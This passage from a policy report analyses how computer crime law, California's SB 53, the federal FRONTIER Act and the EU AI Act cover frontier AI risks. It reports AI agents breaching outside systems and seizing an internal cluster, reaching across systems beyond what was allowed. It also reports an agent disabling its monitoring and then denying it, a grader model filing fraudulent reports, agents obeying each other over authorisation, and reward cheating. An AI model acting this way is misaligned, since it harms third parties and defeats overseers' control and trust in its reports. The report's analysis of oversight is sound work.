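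A narrower option is a new offence. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be a crime. Legislators would need to define "release" carefully, because OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

### Civil claims

The hacking statute also lets victims sue, but only for loss caused by "a violation", so intent still matters. Courts may be more flexible about this in civil suits than in criminal cases. When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an AI browser that was using customers' accounts, the court applied the ordinary rules and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Perplexity's position was quite different from OpenAI's, though, because customers had asked the browser to shop for them, and Amazon alleged that the access continued after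 it had expressly withdrawn permission.

Negligence avoids the problem because it depends on whether a company took reasonable care. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A victim would have to show that the company was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care for an AI developer.

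Hugging Face would have some strong evidence. OpenAI has said that it did not monitor the models' reasoning during this test, and that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the setup it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI could answer that it had tested the isolation and that the models used flaws nobody knew about. At least in California, it could not simply argue that the models acted by themselves, because a recent law generally rules out that defence.

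Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, notes that breach of contract may be an even simpler claim when an agent violates a website's terms of use.

All these claims compensate for harm that has already occurred. The Medicare breach exposed no patient records, as far as OpenAI could tell, so a court might award little beyond the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. A regulator can learn a great deal about a model from a near miss that would lead to almost no damages.

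### What cyber rules miss

A law that clearly held a company responsible for every break-in by its agents would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare cases and many of the others on OpenAI's page. It would not cover the October cases, because the agents were working on OpenAI's own code with OpenAI's permission.

It would also miss part of the July incident. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. For safety, this is at least as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, since a model that controls the computers it runs on is harder to stop. Prosecutors could charge an outsider or a rogue employee who did this, but they can hardly charge OpenAI, because it would be both the defendant and the victim.

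Computer crime law does not cover false reports either. In the latest of the 19 cases, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. A company that believed such reports might release a dangerous model in good faith. An employee who submitted false reports could lose their job, but would not have hacked anything. Duties to report incidents, such as those in California's SB 53 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, are a more natural way to deal with such conduct than criminal law.

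### Over-persistence or early loss of control?

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mostly to its models' persistence. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly thought the grading program also required proof of how they had found it, so days of hacking gained them nothing. During an earlier training run, similar attempts to cheat had become more common and had earned rewards.

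Persistence caused trouble in another OpenAI model, the one that disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and Mowshowitz notes that it was just as persistent in trying to get around the limits of its test environment. Staff were monitoring the model, so they paused access, made changes, and then restored access.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested the October cases may also be "benign" over-persistence. But the company added that it did not have a "satisfying explanation", and it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring in particular. Determination to finish a coding job could explain why an agent removed a monitor, but it explains less well why the agent then denied it.

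The other reading is that these are early cases of loss of control. Some critics rejected that description of the July breach and called it "human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had chosen to reduce the safeguards. That objection is fair for July but doesn't apply to October, when the agents weakened the safeguards themselves.

The July agents also took directions from each other. One of them hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised this was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

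Strictly, loss of control also requires that people cannot readily stop the system. OpenAI could stop the models once it knew what they were doing, and it began shutting down the test runs on the day of its alert. But for more than a week before the alert, it was unaware of the problem.

The two readings are compatible because one describes a cause, over-persistence, and the other a result, loss of control. The remedy depends on the cause. If the models are merely too persistent, OpenAI can train them to stop when a task is impossible, and it has begun to do so. If they tend to avoid being watched, good behaviour in tests will be weaker evidence that the training has worked, especially when models can recognise a test.

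OpenAI has also changed its procedures since July, and staff must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule works only if the alert reaches staff, and the agent on 3 October had switched off alerts to the security team.

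## California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act

Computer crime law applies only after an AI agent has broken into something, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies earlier. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows much of SB 53's wording and adds outside assessors and a power to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it.

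SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both name weapons and loss of control directly, so neither relies on a hacking score as a proxy for those dangers. However, neither contains a test for them.

### Two definitions of catastrophic risk

The duties in both texts depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". The July bill closely follows California's definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces.

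| Part of the definition | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | The same, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon |
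| Conduct without meaningful human oversight | A cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | The same |
| Evading control | Escaping the control of the developer or user | The same |

A risk must meet the size requirement and one of the other three. A model that might escape its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably contribute to harm on that scale.

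The weapons wording in SB 53 leaves out cyber weapons. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the model is neither helping with a CBRN weapon nor acting without human oversight. SB 53 therefore covers a model that hacks alone but probably not one that makes human hackers much better. The July bill closes this gap.

The two texts also measure weapons help differently. SB 53's term "expert-level" describes the quality of the help, and the evidence for that depends on the test. A state lawyer could cite o3's high score on the written virology test, and the developer's lawyer could cite beginners' failures in the laboratory trial.

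"Not publicly available" describes whether people could get the help elsewhere, so it could cover fairly ordinary advice. If a beginner uploads a photograph of a dying cell culture and the model works out what went wrong, no website contains that answer, although any competent technician could have given it. A developer might argue that help is publicly available if a free open-weight model gives the same answer. Both texts exclude information that people can find in a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival's chatbot doesn't count as a public source. But the July bill's weapons clause doesn't repeat those words, so the developer's argument would have some basis.

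### What counts as an incident

Both texts require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and here the differences are larger.

| Type of incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets into the model's weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
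| The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Only outside a test designed to bring this out, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same |

Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights until the theft led to an injury, even if the model were the most capable in the world.

The July bill drops the injury requirement but doesn't define "loss of control". If staff shut down a runaway agent within an hour of noticing it, the developer can argue that it never lost control, because people could still stop the agent. A regulator can answer that nobody controlled the agent before staff noticed it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the regime, would have to settle this by regulation or guidance, or leave it to the courts.

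### Which companies have duties

Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties depend on a developer's finances.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | No requirement |
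| FRONTIER Act, large | Over $50 million in the past 36 months | At least $1 billion in the past 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over $5 billion in the past 36 months | At least $10 billion in the past 36 months |

The federal tiers would include a well-funded start-up that has only just begun to sell its model, which California's would miss. But a company must meet both the revenue and the spending requirement, so a laboratory that spent $4 billion of its investors' money on a model for its own research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier under both texts. Frontier developers in that tier must publish a report when they release a model and must report critical safety incidents. This laboratory would never release a model, so it would only have to report incidents, which is very little to require of a company that exists to automate AI research.

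The Under Secretary could raise the federal thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. The bill requires the official to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If better training methods made a dangerous model possible with 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could extend the law to it.

Most specialised biology models would also fall outside both texts. Evo 2 was trained with far too little computing power to qualify, and a much larger successor might still not qualify, because the texts cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

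### Publishing, reporting and internal use

| Duty | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Large developers, subject to federal minimum requirements |
| Publish a report on each new model at release | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Send the government a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers, normally every three months | Large developers, normally every three months |
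| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Pay for an outside check | No | Large developers yearly; very large developers continuously |
| Maximum ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

The July bill's framework must cover how the developer sets its own risk thresholds, assesses models against them, protects the weights and responds to incidents. It must also explain how the developer decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. SB 53 also requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks. Covering internal use is an advance on Executive Order 14409, whose access period depends on a planned release.

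Neither text requires anyone outside the company to examine a model before staff start using it. The public report is due only on deployment, which both texts define as making a model available to a third party. A company could give a new model to all its engineers the day after sending its quarterly summary, and regulators might first read about it three months later.

Because the federal penalty accrues daily, it could grow quickly. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government about it. If a developer took 29 days to report a loss of control under the July bill, it would be 26 days late, and the maximum penalty would be $26 million. That would be a minor expense for the largest developers, but a much stronger reason to report than a single $1 million fine.

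### Independent verification organisations

The July bill has two kinds of outside check. One is a yearly audit, in which an auditor with no financial interest in the developer checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

The second check is meant to address that weakness. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. To become an IVO, an organisation would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would grant a licence only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

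The IVO then has access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those connected with internal use. At least every six months, it sends the company and the Under Secretary a report at the same time. The company has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the response is adequate. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

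Developers could redact trade secrets and security details from the public version of an IVO report, but the government could read the full report. This would avoid the problem METR had with redactions at Anthropic.

The standard an IVO must apply is less satisfactory. Under the bill, risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $300 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will contribute to a pandemic costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Doubling the estimated benefits would let it pass with twice the risk. Unlike the result of a cyber range, this calculation depends on estimates of benefits and risk, neither of which anybody can measure well.

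The bill also doesn't expressly require a company to carry out an IVO's recommendations. The company must explain what it has done or intends to do about them, and the Under Secretary would specify by regulation when corrective action is mandatory. An IVO can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives the IVO a reason to record the problems it finds. But the developer chooses the IVO, and one known to be strict may find fewer clients.

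The system would also start slowly. If the July bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first IVO received its licence in January 2028, the largest developers would have until January 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until July 2029.

### Emergency orders

The emergency power, by contrast, would be available immediately. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer has no sales.

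The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. It would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

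The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Otherwise, a company could use a suspended model to train a replacement.

The trigger is the Secretary's judgement rather than a score. If the department has published a relevant testing method, it must apply that method before making a final finding, but the bill doesn't require it to publish one. The bill also defines "imminent" loosely, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, when a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable chance of harm. On a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend any model with a material chance of contributing to a disaster, even if the disaster were years away, because the risk is present today. A court might well read the phrase more narrowly.

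The bill would also make this power the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision appears to be a response to the export controls on Fable and Mythos. But Commerce based those controls on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which officials could argue is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

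### Three invented events

In the first event, a very large developer discovers that its chatbot gave a beginner expert-level help with growing a dangerous virus. The police arrest the beginner before anyone is hurt.

This is the danger that both weapons clauses describe, but it isn't a critical safety incident under either text, because no catastrophic risk has led to harm. The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines therefore don't apply. The duty in both texts to tell the authorities within 24 hours about an incident that threatens someone's life doesn't apply either, because it also requires a critical safety incident. California would learn of the case from the news or, if the developer treated it as relevant to internal use, from the developer's next summary at the earliest. Under the July bill, an IVO would probably have to withdraw its favourable assessment within seven days of reaching that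 conclusion, and might refer the matter to the Secretary.

In the second event, an agent leaves its test environment overnight, looks around the internet, and damages nothing. Staff find it in the morning and shut it down. SB 53 requires an incident report only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July bill requires a report within 72 hours if this was a loss of control, which the developer might dispute. The deception clause is nearly the same in both texts, and the OpenAI agent that removed a monitor and then denied it comes closer to meeting it.

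In the third event, a company finds that its models have doubled the speed of its research. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act mentions research acceleration. The speedup injures no one, and the company has kept control of its models, so it has no incident to report.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives a novice expert weapons help, no attack follows | No incident report | No incident report; probably a supplementary IVO report and perhaps an emergency order |
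| Agent leaves its test environment without harm | No incident report, unless it involved serious deception | Report within 72 hours, if this counts as loss of control |
| Models double a company's research speed | No specific duty | No specific duty |

Research acceleration might still be covered indirectly, but only if a developer or an IVO chooses to treat it as a catastrophic risk. Both texts require a large developer to follow the framework it has published. If a company's framework under the law includes a threshold for research speed, as Anthropic's voluntary policy does, the commitments tied to that threshold become legally binding. But a company can leave the threshold out, or change it later and publish a justification within 30 days. Under the July bill, an IVO could also decide that faster research had made its last assessment obsolete.

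### The bill in Congress and the laws of three states

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared with state laws in June. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven other or related AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

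One major dispute was over state law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier laws. The July bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names all three states' laws as targets. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said the single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules.

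New York's RAISE Act shows that state laws were already becoming more uniform. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that it be amended to remove the ban and replace most of the text with wording modelled on SB 53. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is stricter than California's law but has the same basic design, in which the developer chooses the tests.

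The July bill's ban on state rules would have taken effect immediately, but the first federal frameworks would not have been due until a year after enactment, and the federal channel for incident reports could have taken 180 days to set up. Developers might therefore have had no working duty to report incidents to anyone for up to six months.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also criticised the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The July bill does have a confidential channel for the public to report incidents, which employees could presumably use. But the bill doesn't protect those employees from being fired, whereas SB 53 protects certain staff. Other campaigners were more positive. In one of the statements of support that Capitol Releases reproduces, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, said that the narrower limits on state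 law and the strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence that Congress was changing its approach quickly.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Without a Republican sponsor, the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress, which ends in January.

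Two newer proposals would give the government more control over individual models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. Three House members from both parties outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the first bill to deal directly with AI that improves itself. Under the act, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, so the company in the third invented event could finally have a legal duty. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, but its emergency powers would start almost immediately.

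### Who should choose the tests?

SB 53 and the July bill name the dangers that Executive Order 14409 leaves out, but they let developers decide what result shows that a model is dangerous. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute objected, arguing that technology companies had shown they couldn't be trusted to write their own safety rules. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits and closer examination of models before both internal and external use.

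Anthropic's experience gives this objection some support, even though the company is more open than most. It revised its higher weapons threshold two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, which it judged to be below that threshold. Anthropic may have been right, but under a law that requires companies to follow their own thresholds, a regulator would have had no independent basis for disagreeing.

The usual reply is that a test written into law would soon be out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report defends SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. Cyber testing,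 the most mature field, supports the concern about outdated tests, because models have already beaten UK AISI's hardest cyber range. Most leading models would also now pass an expert-level virology test.

This is a good argument against writing a particular benchmark into a statute, but a weaker one for leaving the choice to developers, because a regulator can replace an outdated test without going back to Congress. The July bill already allows something like this. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks and for IVO assessments, and must review the framework requirements every year. The Under Secretary could require every IVO to run the same few biology tests, with the same cutoffs, and let each IVO add its own. Two IVOs could still disagree about a model, but a developer couldn't avoid a bad result by hiring the one with the easiest tests.

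A common cutoff for research speed or loss of control would be hard to defend today. METR's estimates of research speed, for example, varied widely with the method. In these areas, the better argument for SB 53 is that it collects evidence for later rules, which is how Singer and colleagues describe its purpose. The injury requirement in its definition of a critical safety incident works against that purpose. Most of the agent incidents that OpenAI published in 2026 hurt nobody, but regulators learned more from them about how models overstep than from any framework. California could learn about such cases as they happen by removing the few words that require injury, without first agreeing on a single test.

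## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, like California's SB 53, leaves most of the testing to developers. But since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has been able to demand information, examine a model, order changes and impose fines. Under the Act's main compliance code, developers follow the same procedure for biological weapons and loss of control as for hacking.

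### Which models the Act singles out

The strictest rules apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which is one with "high-impact capabilities", meaning roughly that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise theirs but not lower it.

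A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* sets out. That can be well before training ends. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they should know when a model will meet the condition. A developer can still argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must be based on the model's capabilities.

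The computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations is getting out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, most of them far from the frontier.

The Act probably doesn't cover specialised biology models. Evo 2 falls below the computing threshold, so the Commission would have to designate it for the Act to apply. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, which the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* says must show "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. A model that only reads and writes DNA would be unlikely to meet that definition.

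Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of systemic risk from the Act's recitals, including lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons and problems in controlling autonomous models.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

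The Act contains little detail on how to carry out these duties. That detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers had not signed by August 2025. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

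The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. Signatories must look for any systemic risk their model might pose, and must always assess four specified risks.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Making attacks or accidents easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
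| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or key decision-makers |

For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with the risk tiers defined in its own framework, adding a safety margin for errors. The signatory can go ahead if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or restrict the model, then repeat the assessment. By the day the model goes on the market, the AI Office should have a Model Report explaining the decision.

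### A chatbot and biological weapons

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell it in Europe. In one of the company's risk scenarios, a biology graduate uses the chatbot to grow a known virus.

The Code accepts many kinds of evidence, including written questions, red-teaming, simulations and studies of human uplift, and it doesn't require any particular test. The tests must be at least "state of the art". Testers must get as much out of the model as a real attacker could, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, which is too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in Massachusetts. A company would more likely combine written tests and team exercises with published trials of older models.

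Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, judged partly by its benchmark scores. This would exempt many smaller models, but rarely a new flagship. The second covers a company that searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. The company can then proceed without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception could matter in biology, where few people know how to run a good trial.

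In one hypothetical case, the chatbot beats virologists on written questions, and neither the company nor the evaluators can rule out that it would give a beginner real help. The company's framework has two tiers, much like Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, and the company decides that the chatbot has reached only the first. It adds classifiers, tests them against jailbreaks and rates the remaining risk as acceptable. The Code allows a rating in words, such as "moderate", so the AI Office may receive a careful argument without a numerical estimate of the risk.

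The office would at least see the evidence, because the Model Report has to include all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The company can't remove trade secrets from the office's copy the way Anthropic removed evidence from METR's public report.

### The same chatbot and loss of control

For loss of control, the company might imagine a scenario in which the chatbot, working as a coding agent, switches off its own monitoring and copies itself to an outside server. It could test for this in a simulated office network and study "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. The company must use outside evaluators on the same terms as for biology.

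The tiers are harder to write. For the four listed risks, a signatory must define them by what a model can do, and may add what it tends to do. Defining tiers by capability alone suits biological weapons, because a human attacker supplies the intent to cause harm. But a tier such as "can copy itself to another server" doesn't cover how likely the model is to try.

At least one tier must also be higher than the model has reached. In June, METR couldn't set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities by testing, so a company with a similar model might have to rely on judgement to show that the model hadn't reached the top tier.

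The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting that it is being evaluated and underperforming, and testers must use methods that reduce this risk. Results must also be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A company can help show this by documenting how the test differs from real use, although documentation doesn't remove the difference.

The Code treats AI research acceleration as a loss-of-control risk, because its definition of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve other models. The company must describe how it uses the chatbot to develop other models, and how it expects to use AI to improve the chatbot over the next six months. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent requirement, although the Code doesn't limit research speed either.

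### Models in development and internal use

On paper, the Code covers a model throughout its life. Signatories must run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when more staff get access, and must stop development or internal use if the risk becomes unacceptable. But the only fixed deadline for the full assessment, which includes outside evaluators, is when the model goes on the market. If the company builds a second model purely for its own research, weak results in the lighter tests might lead to a full assessment, but there is no launch date by which the company must do one.

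The Act may not cover the second model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. These positions are consistent if the model is eventually sold, because the duties can then cover its earlier training, but they are much harder to reconcile if it is never sold. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation" and saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

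In the case of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't apply to its unreleased research model. The AI Office has a stronger claim to jurisdiction over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

### What the AI Office has done since August

Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule, but the EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

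The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 developers received them, according to Soares. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models got additional questions. The office also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

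On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that the office had found that the documents both companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient, and had sent the companies requests for information. These requests cover the same topics as the August ones (security, outside evaluation and monitoring), so they may be the same letters.

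In September, a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had not publicly done any of these things, nor had it announced a fine or used its power to designate a model.

Incident reporting has caused an early dispute. Under the Code, a signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious incident has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and 10 days to report a death. Unlike most incidents under SB 53, a serious breach must be reported even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not report the takeover of the German wiki or a May incident in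 which its agents used RubyGems, a public software registry. Outside researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw at RubyGems. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this and described the agents' tasks there as harmless.

Euractiv notes that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but future incidents may not be. OpenAI's near misses would then be missing from the EU's records for much the same reason as from California's.

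### Models that the United States reviews in secret

The AI Office can examine an American model without seeing the unpublished US testing framework. It can get a Model Report from the developer and use its own powers to demand access and run tests. No public agreement appears to give it the results of the American reviews.

The Code requires a signatory to send its Model Report without redactions "unless they are required by national security laws". The US benchmark is classified, so a developer that knows its score may have to leave it out of the report. The AI Office could still read the results of the developer's own cyber tests, or run a cyber range itself.

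The EU's AI Office would probably see a model later than the US government. The US access period comes before a model goes to trusted partners, while the Model Report is due only when the model reaches the EU market. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report. If the model goes only to American partners, it may never reach the EU market, and no report would be due.

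An American order could also block access altogether. For most of the 18 days of export controls in June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a foreign official use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so EU law could have required access that US law prohibited.

### One procedure for every danger

The main advantage of the European design is that it doesn't use a hacking score as a stand-in for other dangers. A general-purpose model that is poor at hacking but very good at biology goes through the same assessment as one with the opposite strengths. When researchers invent a better test, the "state of the art" requirement covers it without a new law.

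The design also accounts for weak tests, because it requires the company to justify going ahead and to set a safety margin that allows for flaws in the evidence. If the biology tests are inconclusive, the company should therefore assume more danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

Equal legal standing doesn't make the tests equally good. Each company chooses its own tiers and safety margin, and the state of the art in testing may be poor. If two companies got the same ambiguous results on loss of control but allowed for different amounts of error, they could reach opposite decisions, and the AI Office would have no clear test to settle which was right. In a similar dispute about hacking, it could run both models on the same cyber range and see which one broke in.

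For biology, the AI Office could reduce this problem with common minimum tests, as the Under Secretary could under the FRONTIER Act. For loss of control, it would probably learn more from access to a company's monitoring records than from another score. Either approach would require experienced staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's lead drafters had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit.

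## Plans to widen United States oversight beyond cyber

The European Union deals with hacking, biological weapons and loss of control through a single law. The closest current US equivalent is a page of promises that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. A federal task force has until about 12 February 2027 to work out what should follow.

### The accord of 29 September

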